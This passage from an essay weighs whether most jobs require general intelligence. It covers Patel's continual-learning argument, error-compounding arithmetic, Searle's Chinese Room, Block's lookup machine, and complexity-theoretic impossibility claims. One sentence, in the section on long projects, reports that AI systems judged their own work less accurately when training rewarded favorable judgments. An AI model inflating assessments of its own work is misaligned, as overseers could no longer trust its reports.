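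Patel (2025) later made the claim more strongly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, concluding that it is "not possible to automate even a single job" by giving a model a predefined set of skills. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a system could easily be trained for it. Patel thought both were right but that the researcher had missed the point. He argued that the slides look the way they do because of how that laboratory prepares them, and that the next small task will also be specific to the laboratory, so building a training pipeline for each task would not be worthwhile.

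The two claims are consistent only if jobs can disappear without a machine doing any one of them in full, for instance because three editors with good tools can do the work of four. The December claim is too strong if it covers jobs in general, because push-button lifts needed only a few predefined skills to replace lift operators. The claim is more plausible for the knowledge work Patel had in mind, where much of the job depends on the laboratory's habits and the client's preferences.

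His forecast barely changed between June and December. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to pick up any white-collar job as easily as a person does, learning as it works. In December he expected a company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level would take perhaps another five to ten years. He also expected that by 2030 companies would have made real progress on continual learning without automating all knowledge work, and that he would then be pointing to some other missing ability. He admits that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples) and reasoning had each looked like the last obstacle, so continual learning may be necessary but not enough.

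The lack of learning may also be less of an obstacle than Patel thinks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied under Patel's June essay, agreed that large-scale white-collar automation was unlikely without further progress. But he thought that on most useful tasks the models failed first because they were poor at acting on their own and easily confused. If so, we can't tell from Patel's experience with the models of 2025 how much the lack of learning held them back, because they were failing for several reasons.

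### Byrnes on finding new work

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, sets a higher standard for "AGI" in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025). He uses the term for a combination of chips, software and remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, doing research, learning new skills, and operating an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. He thought the language models of 2025 would fail completely if asked to write a business plan, start the company and run it for years.

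Byrnes bases this standard on economics. Economists reject the "lump of labor" idea that there is a fixed amount of work, which newcomers can use up. Byrnes wrote in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* a few months earlier that when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people then find new productive things to do and labor keeps its value. He expects AGI to behave like such a population and find new opportunities, to which he sees no practical limit. Software that could do every current job but nothing else would be unable to take up those opportunities.

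This shows convincingly that automating current jobs differs from replacing human labor, but it leaves open whether the current jobs themselves require general intelligence. In Patel's 2026 interview with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind recalled that David Ricardo worried two centuries ago that machines would take over the jobs he saw around him. Imas says that they did, and that people moved into services and other new work, so that the share of working-age Americans with jobs is now close to its record. The machines that took over Ricardo's list had no general intelligence at all. (Phil Trammell, the other economist, objected that in a sense nothing has yet been fully automated, if one also counts the labor that went into making the machines.)

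Byrnes's argument applies directly to jobs that consist largely of finding new things to do. A founder, a research scientist or a sales director has no stable list of tasks for anyone to copy. Such jobs are a minority, so AI might automate most current jobs even if it can't do these.

Patel infers from companies' slow adoption of AI that it still lacks abilities human workers have. Some people instead blame the time any new technology takes to spread. Patel answers them with another of Byrnes's arguments, that skilled, experienced immigrants join an economy immediately and AGI could do whatever they do. He adds that software with a human worker's abilities should be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a company's whole message archive in minutes and an employer could copy it once it had proved good at the job.

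The inference is weaker than it looks, because many skilled immigrants don't start work in their field immediately. A competent foreign accountant may spend years requalifying before being allowed to sign an audit. AI faces similar rules, and questions about who is liable for its mistakes. Patel's own hiring is better evidence, because no regulator prevents him from using a model to edit transcripts, and he still pays a person to do it after trying a model.

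### What happens over a hundred steps

The earlier 1,000-step example generalizes to projects of any length. If each of *n* steps depends on the one before, and a system gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of finishing without a mistake is *pⁿ*. A 100-step project succeeds only 37 percent of the time at 99 percent accuracy per step, and 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. A system that looks almost perfect in a demonstration of two or three steps may therefore fail most long projects.

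The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the project, that nobody checks the work, and that mistakes at different steps are independent of each other. The last assumption matters a good deal, because an average success rate of 99 percent per step can produce very different results. If all the mistakes fall in one project out of every hundred, the other 99 succeed, but if every project has exactly one mistake, they all fail.

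Checking changes the result more. Suppose the system checks each step before going on, catches a share *c* of its mistakes, never rejects good work, and tries again until the check passes. The chance that a step ends up right rises from *p* to

*p* / (1 − *c*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 99 percent, the results are as follows.

| Mistakes the check catches | Steps that end up right | Projects of 100 steps that succeed |
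|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 90% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99.99% | 99% |

Adding a check that catches nine in ten of a system's mistakes helps about as much as cutting the number of mistakes it makes to a tenth. This favors narrow automation, because many checks are easy to run and require no broad understanding, such as checking whether a bank reconciliation balances.

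But retrying works only if the second attempt has a fresh chance of success. It can fix a slip, such as a misread digit, but not a step that the system lacks the knowledge to do. Suppose the accountant's software never slips, but one step in a hundred is of a kind it doesn't understand and always gets wrong. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average and completes 37 percent of 100-step projects without error, but retrying doesn't help. A check can at best pass the step to a person. If the check catches nine such steps in ten and the person gets them right, 90 percent of projects succeed, as before, but a person has to step in on about six projects out of ten.

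So the arithmetic alone is not an argument for general intelligence, but it becomes one if most of the remaining failures come from novelty. Checking the work is then harder too, since a system that doesn't understand a case may not be able to tell that it has handled it badly. Greenblatt names self-assessment as one of two areas where AI lagged behind people in 2025, saying it was worse at keeping its judgments of its own work accurate when training rewarded favorable ones.

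### Notes, retraining and other substitutes

If continual learning is the missing ability, developers may be able to do without it. The simplest substitute is a memory file, where the system writes notes to read at the start of its next session. Another is a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. An accountant's software could then start each morning by reading all its notes on a client.

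Patel had seen notes fail in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which condenses a long session into a summary so that it can carry on. He found that it would often then undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to do worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

However, the saxophone example exaggerates how hard it is to teach office work through written notes. Much of what an accountant learns in the first month fits easily into a sentence, such as that one client always pays late in August or that a partner wants figures in thousands. A note that gave the reason would have prevented the mistake in Claude Code. How to tell an anxious client that the business is losing money is harder to write down, as with playing the saxophone. The value of memory files depends mostly on how much of an ordinary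 job can be written down, which neither Patel nor his critics measured.

Some lessons also need learning only once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less skeptical than Patel in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. In his experience, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. That helps with a task that stays the same from month to month, but not with the biologist's slides if the laboratory changes its stain.

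Developers could instead retrain the model often. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, described this approach in a comment on Patel's essay. The developer would train the model further on new data every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the model's own work. He calls the early version of this method unprincipled and expects a more elegant one to replace it. He gave a 50% chance that AI will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel does, because he expects AI that writes code better than people to speed up the research.

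Patel doubts that such training resembles human learning, since nobody had to build practice exercises for each part of his editors' work. Greenblatt thinks the difference is one of degree. He guesses that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI needs more examples for each adjustment and is worse at judging the outcome, but he saw it improving at both. For the podcast tasks, he thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve the problem and that the AI could run the process itself. He suggested that companies hadn't turned this into a convenient product because they had easier improvements to make elsewhere.

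At least one developer has reportedly moved toward training on the kind of feedback that Patel found missing. A sponsor's message in the notes to Patel's 2026 interview says that Cursor, which makes programming software, used reinforcement learning with written feedback to help train its Composer 2.5 model. Unlike a score, a written comment can explain a mistake. But the message is an advertisement, and it describes a developer improving a model before release, which is far from an assistant that remembers what its employer told it two months earlier.

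Patel's objection about cost is harder to answer. He accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use a web browser, because every copy then has the skill. He thinks people underrate, though, how much of a job is specific to one company, where only one customer would pay for the training. Automation could make this training cheap, but something would have to decide what each workplace's model needs to learn, design the practice, and check whether it worked. If human engineers do that, they supply the general ability, as they did in Drexler's early stages. If software does it for whatever job a customer brings, retraining is a slow form of the general learning it was meant to replace.

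AI that needs many examples to learn a job may still be good enough for employers. Greenblatt expects AI to reach very high performance while still learning less from each example than the best people do. He expects it to do this by using far more data, and by having developers train one model and then deploy many copies. A firm that pays for results has no reason to care if its software needed 10,000 examples to learn what a trainee learns from ten, as long as the examples exist and the software is affordable.

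### Removing the surprises

Firms can also change the work so that fewer new situations arise. Factory owners mechanized weaving without building a machine that worked like a handloom weaver. They used standardized yarn, fixed the loom in place, and had people mend broken threads. An accounting firm could similarly require clients to send every invoice in one electronic format, so that its software never had to decipher the bookkeeper's spreadsheet. Klotz points out that general intelligence is unnecessary and wasteful in a stable, predictable environment. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it. He is writing about evolution, but the same holds for a workplace, and employers can deliberately make a workplace predictable.

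People with general intelligence have to redesign each process, but only once. The bigger limit on redesign is that many new situations come from outside the firm. An employer can standardize invoices, but not bereavements, lawsuits or a competitor's new product, and a firm that turned away every client with an unusual problem would lose them to one that didn't. Redesign should therefore go further in work such as payroll than in nursing or litigation.

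A person can handle whatever surprises remain. This is often the most practical answer, but anyone who gives it accepts the third step of the argument, because the software isn't doing the job by itself. In the calculation above, a system that did 99 steps in 100 correctly still needed help with most projects. Employment might still fall a great deal, but each job would be only partly automated, and functional AGI has to do the whole job.

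### An occupation held out of training

The remaining disagreement is about breadth. Suppose developers train one model on the records and exercises of 900 occupations, and it does all 900 well, even when something unexpected happens. Someone who favors the narrow route will say that it has learned 900 jobs. A critic will say that it couldn't handle the surprises of so many jobs without a general ability to learn new ones. Both explanations fit its performance in those 900 occupations, so a test that could decide between them is how well it does in an occupation it wasn't trained on.

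To test a model for general intelligence, its developers would pick an occupation at random, such as ship chartering, before training begins. They would keep the work records and practice exercises of that occupation and closely related ones out of the training data. After training, they would give the model what a new employee gets, including the manuals, a supervisor who answers questions, and several months of real work. A human newcomer would start at the same time. The model's improvement would matter more than its first-day results. If it did respectably at first on the parts that resemble other office jobs but didn't improve, it would have broad skills but not general intelligence. If it improved about as fast as the newcomer, with about as much help, it would have most of what "general" means.

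The developers could also measure how much practice a system needs for each new occupation as it learns more of them. If the 900th takes as many exercises as the tenth, training on many jobs has only added to the list of jobs the system can do. If the number of exercises falls steadily toward what a human trainee needs, learning many jobs is making the system more general, and the disagreement becomes about how far the number has to fall.

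The test has to exclude practice in the occupation, but it can allow reading about it, since human trainees read textbooks too. Excluding all such reading is probably impossible anyway, because a model trained on much of the internet will have read about chartering. Testers who want to be stricter could invent a company with its own products, software and rules. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's original puzzles, similarly uses small, unfamiliar environments, though these take far less time to master than a trade.

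The indirect evidence from 2025 favored the critics. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that November that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, which explains why many forecasters pushed back their dates for AGI that year, describes the earlier hope that training on subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, would carry over to messier ones. Patel draws the same lesson from the companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn such skills on the job soon. But he concedes that teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, so a company might do that even if its models could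 learn on the job.

A model could also fail the test on ship chartering but still do its 900 occupations from start to finish, without people handling the exceptions or engineers rebuilding it for each employer. That would refute the argument that most jobs require general intelligence, because the model could handle the new situations that come up in ordinary work without being able to learn a new trade.

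## The case that machines will not reach true general intelligence

If most jobs need a general ability to learn, as Patel argues, then the reach of automation depends on whether machines will ever have that ability. Plenty of people say they won't, but they don't all mean the same thing. They make at least four separate claims:

- No computer program amounts to a mind merely by running, however well it performs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the best-known argument for this.
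- Learning to behave like a person takes more computation than anyone will have. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems.
- The methods that AI companies use now won't produce general intelligence, though other methods might. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who long worked at Meta, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think so.
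- The idea of general intelligence is confused, so there is nothing definite for a machine to reach. LeCun holds this view too, and Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make a related complaint about the term "AGI".

All four arguments could be correct and AI could still do most current jobs. They imply a limit on automation only if those jobs require the ability that machines are said to lack. Patel argues that jobs do require continual learning. Searle never argued that they require understanding, and his Chinese room example assumes that a man who understands no Chinese can follow rules to answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker.

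### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't include this detail. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He can't read Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background facts about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the symbols he returns are answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument from this case has four steps:

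1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person can follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. Following the rules is therefore not enough for understanding.
4. So a computer can't understand anything merely because it runs the right program.

Many critics attack the third step. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that his head would now hold two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thought this absurd, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only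 which symbol follows which. He added that if turning inputs into outputs by a program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too.

Searle and his critics each assume what they need to prove. Searle assumes that nothing inside a person could understand something the person doesn't, which proponents of the systems reply deny. They assume that the right inputs, outputs and program are enough for understanding, which he set out to question.

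Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* makes the stronger claim that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. These models place words with related meanings close together on a numerical map, like the one Drexler proposed for services, instead of following the kind of rules one pictures in the room. Someone who thinks meaning lies in how symbols relate to one another will find it harder to dismiss this as the manipulation of meaningless symbols. But Searle meant his argument to cover every possible program, and a person with enough time could do a language model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what the numbers stood for.

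The size of the calculation makes the example less persuasive. If each word of a reply took a trillion arithmetic steps and the man did one a second, he would need about 32,000 years to produce the first word. We are confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese because we picture a man with a rulebook, and that confidence may not carry over to a process on that scale.

Searle denied only that running a program is sufficient for thinking. He thought that machines obviously can think, because brains are machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a broader conclusion, that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. But Searle thought a machine made of other materials might think too if it had the right causal powers. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind, which he called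 "weak AI".

Searle assumes in this example that the machine performs perfectly. If the papers were letters from an insurance company's Chinese customers, the company could pay Searle to answer them, and his replies would be as good as a native-speaking clerk's. If he is right, software might do every job well without understanding any of the work.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine, with no person inside it, that could hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations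 that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

The machine responds sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly but may know very little about chess.

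Block then extended the idea to a robot. Sense organs can distinguish only a limited number of inputs, so in principle programmers could list every possible sequence of sights and sounds and store a suitable action for each. Such a robot could do the accountant's job, and every other job, by looking up what to do next. Block added that programmers could update the tapes periodically to include news.

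Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Unlike Searle, he wasn't arguing that a program can't be enough. If designers gave a machine mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he wrote, the intelligence it showed would be its own. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even Block's narrower conclusion, arguing that the reason to deny intelligence to the machine Block imagined is its linguistic behavior, not its inner process.

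A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. Arranging them as a branching tree, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say, saves a great deal of space, but the tree would still have 10<sup>90</sup> branches by the judge's sixth sentence, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

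Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His reply is fair, but it doesn't support the suspicion that real software is a lookup table. A machine of ordinary size couldn't get through a year of accountancy using a table of complete answers. It would have to use regularities in what it has learned to handle combinations of events for which nobody stored a reply.

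The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid this explosion of possibilities. Block pointed out that anyone who adds such a condition to the definition of intelligence concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He is right about the definition, but good behavior can still be strong evidence of intelligence in any machine that people could build.

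How strongly a machine's performance suggests intelligence depends on the test. Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out keywords and turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A small collection of tricks can easily fake a short, friendly conversation, but it would be much harder to fake months of varied work that way for clients who will complain if the figures are wrong.

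### A proof about Dr. Ingenia

Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine with a human mind is possible in principle. But they argue that machine learning could not produce one in a practical amount of time.

Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal working conditions. The engineer can collect as many error-free examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. The task is to find a program *A*, within some limit on size, that satisfies

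Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *n* is the length of its description, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the behaviors that a person might show in that situation. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be small but must not shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated. If five behaviors out of 1,000 would be human-like, choosing at random succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia only has to do slightly better. The learning method doesn't have to succeed on every run.

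The proof shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another problem that has no fast solution:

1. In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, there is a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to find out which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the work grows out of control as the questions get longer (given assumptions that most computer scientists accept).
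3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the puzzle's questions and answers as if they were situations and behaviors.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that beats guessing. If none exists, it can't. Testing the result on fresh questions shows which is true.
5. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since that is impossible, Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

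Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behavior, but the proof applies it to data from any source. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on cryptographically scrambled data. The proof therefore rules out a method that can learn everything, and computer scientists already knew that no such method exists.

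If the proof worked as it stands, one could replace "human behavior" with "labels on photographs" and prove that computers can't learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. Computers learned to sort ImageNet more than a decade ago, because researchers used networks whose design suits pictures. Similarly, no known method quickly solves every possible Sudoku of any size, but computers can quickly solve the ones in newspapers.

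To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behavior mathematically and show that it is hard to learn despite its structure. Guerzhoy sees serious barriers to repairing it but doesn't claim that learning human behavior is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues most wanted to challenge the belief that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has shown that it is.

Even a repaired proof would have limited consequences for jobs. An employer who needs correct tax returns doesn't mind if software prepares them in a way no person would. Van Rooij and colleagues doubt that AI can replace workers without requiring many more hidden and badly paid ones. They may be right about some companies, but that is a claim about how firms use labor, and the theorem doesn't establish it. They also extend the intractability result to separate abilities such as language and perception,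 which would affect a great many jobs. The ImageNet objection is most damaging to this extension, because recognizing pictures is part of perception.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that mathematics itself stands in the way:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings.
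2. Such a system keeps changing how its parts interact, so no set of equations describes it well enough to predict what it will do.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So nobody can make a computer do what the human system does.

They accept that AI can be very useful for tasks regular enough to model. Their conclusion is about matching human intelligence as a whole.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replied that the argument shows at most that present mathematics can't model the brain perfectly, and that AI may not need such a model. The second objection seems decisive against the argument as it stands. Chess programs beat every human player without modeling any player's brain. Similarly, language-model developers wrote a training procedure that found the models' parameters, without ever writing equations for English conversation.

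Landgrebe and Smith answer that the training data are a sample from a world that keeps changing, so what a model has learned will sooner or later stop applying. That is plausible, but it is Patel's argument about novelty and no longer one about the mathematics of brains. The possible remedies are the same as for Patel's argument.

### LeCun and Marcus on present methods

Most people who object to present methods still expect machines to reach general intelligence eventually. LeCun, for example, said in May 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI, in remarks transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. One of his reasons is the limited amount of data in text. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours but has already seen as much data as the largest language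 models have read.

The comparison shows less than it seems to, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so the quantity of data exaggerates how much there is to learn. LeCun adds that blind children get their data through touch, but they grow up as intelligent as anyone else without all that visual data, which suggests that quantity isn't what matters. Many current models also train on images as well as text.

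LeCun would prefer to build "world models", systems that learn to predict the results of an action and use the predictions to plan. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, recommends the same approach. Fast Company (2025) reports that he considers language models good enough to apply in some valuable ways in the meantime.

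Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, partly agrees with LeCun, a rival. In January 2026 he gave even odds that AGI would arrive within the decade, but not through models built exactly like today's. He thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs (Fortune, 2026).

On the other side, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a physicist who gave a long-standing problem to one of the company's models and had a solution 12 hours later. This is the company's own account of a single case, reported in R&D World, but it concerns the kind of system that LeCun expected to reach a limit. His prediction is hard to score, though, because the word "just" restricts it to scaling alone. Developers now add reinforcement learning, tools and memory to their language models, so if the result reached human level, he could fairly say that scaling alone hadn't done it.

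Marcus gave a lecture at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, which appeared online in March 2026. R&D World quotes him as calling language models "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from people's readiness to see a mind in a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. He argued that the gains from bigger models had begun to fade, citing Meta's Llama 4, which disappointed, and GPT-5, which he thought was "just okay". He also said that these systems often go wrong when a problem differs from what they trained on, a claim he traces to his work in 1998.

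GPT-5 is now poor evidence of a slowdown because later models have clearly outperformed it. The claim about unfamiliar problems has held up better. Brockman put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI but conceded that its models still struggled with some very basic tasks. Richard Sutton, who argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that methods relying on more computing power work best in the long run, has publicly praised Marcus for pointing out the limits of language models.

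Marcus's examples go out of date faster than his claim. He mentioned models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three. When a new model gets these right, a critic can find another mistake and a supporter can say the problem is shrinking. A fairer test would be for Marcus to name a kind of work that a model won't be able to learn before that model comes out.

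He prefers systems with separate parts that work in different ways, and specialized tools such as DeepMind's protein system AlphaFold 3. "Maybe we don't need AGI right now," he told the audience. Someone who wanted to automate jobs one task at a time could also argue that AGI may not be needed yet.

### Two paths

*Retiring "AGI"*, an essay by a researcher whose lab studies how human-like abilities might arise, separates "economic automation" from "synthetic minds" and argues that the first won't develop into the second. The author thinks automation is already under way and that language models will extend it considerably. The author doesn't expect it to invent new sciences or run a company with real vision, but adds that few people do those things either.

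The author gives eight reasons why such systems won't turn into minds. Several concern abilities that could be tested. The models don't keep learning from experience, can't reliably tell what they don't know, and have learned about the world mostly from text rather than by acting in it. Other reasons concern what the models are like inside. They want nothing, act only through tools that people give them, and think only in words and only when prompted. The author argues that a person in a sensory deprivation tank would keep thinking and a language model wouldn't. Longer written reasoning doesn't change this, and neither does software that lets a model plan and use tools, because people write that software and set its permissions.

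The missing abilities matter most for jobs, and developers are working on them. By the essay's reasoning, a language model with lasting memory and reliable self-assessment would probably be a different kind of system, while its makers would call it the next version. Whether automation "grows into" something more general therefore depends partly on what counts as a different kind of system.

The arguments about wanting and agency are weaker evidence than they seem that machines will not reach true general intelligence. The author finds no reason to think that training a model to predict the next word would give it goals. But developers also use reinforcement learning to reward models for results. This doesn't show that models want anything, but it means the author's argument covers only part of their training.

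The essay predicts that the first machines with human-like minds will appear by the mid-2030s and won't be language models. If this is right, functional AGI may well come first, through an approach that does not lead to human-like minds.

### Is anyone generally intelligent?

In December 2025 LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. He said people "suck" at chess, for example, because they can't remember and search enough positions, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Goldfeder and colleagues extend the point to Magnus Carlsen, who they say is good at chess only compared with other people.

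Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation, and argued that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

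Nobody could learn more than a tiny share of all possible rules, but almost all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody has any reason to learn. For example, a rule that sorts cases using ten yes-or-no features has to give a yes or a no for each of 1,024 combinations, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Intelligence can be general without covering all of them, just as a general hospital treats a wider range of illnesses than an eye clinic without treating every possible illness in every possible animal.

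Hassabis's argument has the opposite fault. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. A machine can be capable of carrying out any computation without being able to learn what to compute.

The question about jobs needs a definition between these extremes, based on how wide a range of useful work a person can learn in a few months or years. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reject the term "general intelligence" but accept that people have this ability. They call it an incredible ability to adapt and want AI research to aim for more of it. They propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill in skills that people lack. Such a system would easily count as having human-like general intelligence in the sense that matters for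 learning new work.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Guerzhoy uses the same theorem to make the more hopeful point that a good model exists for any particular computable problem. Human occupations are a small, highly structured part of all possible problems, so we can't infer from the theorem whether one system could learn them all.

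Hanna and Bender object to "AGI" on political grounds. They call it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring abundance, and argue that people choose definitions that suit their finances or ideology. They note that Mark Zuckerberg said he had no one-sentence definition, and that the $100 billion profit threshold comes from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. They think belief in AGI leads officials to treat chatbots as an answer to homelessness or climate change, and helps companies get public money and resist regulation.

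This may well describe how some executives use the word. But other people have defined AGI fairly precisely, as Nilsson did with his employment test, and how many invoices a program can process doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the term. Hanna and Bender also suggest that chatbots are good only at predicting words, which anyone can test by giving them work to do.

### What could prove these claims wrong

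Suppose a company produced software that did every existing job as well as the people who now do it. The table shows which questions that would settle.

| Claim | Would it refute the claim? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| No program is a mind merely by running (Searle) | No | A philosophical argument that the right program is enough |
| Sensible behavior doesn't guarantee intelligence (Block) | No | A philosophical argument that how behavior comes about is irrelevant |
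| Human-like behavior is intractable to learn (van Rooij and colleagues) | Not strictly, since good work need not be human-like | A system that learned to behave like people in complicated, unfamiliar situations |
| Computers can't match human intelligence as a whole (Landgrebe and Smith) | Not strictly, but it would leave little for them to point to | A system that kept up with a changing world as well as people do |
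| Present methods won't reach general intelligence (LeCun, Marcus) | Only if it used those methods and could also learn new jobs | Success in an occupation held out of its training |
| General intelligence is a confused idea (LeCun) | No | A clear definition that researchers found useful |

The claims about present methods are the most testable, provided that their supporters define "present method". No machine's performance could test the claims about minds, so Goldfeder and colleagues set them aside, writing that they offer "no falsifiable test". That is a good reason for an engineer to work on something else, but it doesn't make the claims false.

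Searle considered the objection that we know other people have minds only from how they behave, so we should judge computers by the same standard. He replied that the dispute is about what we are attributing to people when we say they have minds, not about how we know they have them. But he wrote that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would drop that idea once we learned that a program produced the behavior.

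Someone who accepts the systems reply would see no reason to drop it, since on that view the right program makes a system understand. Two people could therefore watch the same software deal with a failing business, read its code together, and agree on everything it did and on whether to use it for such work, but still disagree about whether it knew what bankruptcy was.

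## The case that general intelligence is already here, or has no starting line

Some researchers think that machines have had general intelligence since about 2023, although people who argue about whether jobs need it usually assume that machines don't have it yet. Others think that no date will mark its arrival, because AI improves by degrees and no single degree is special. On either view, employers who put off changes until "true" AGI arrives have no future event to wait for.

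### A claim from 2023

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that AI had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas worked for Google, which makes such models, and Norvig had been a research director there before he moved to Stanford. The best chatbots at the time still made up court cases and got simple sums wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its instructions could include loops and conditions.

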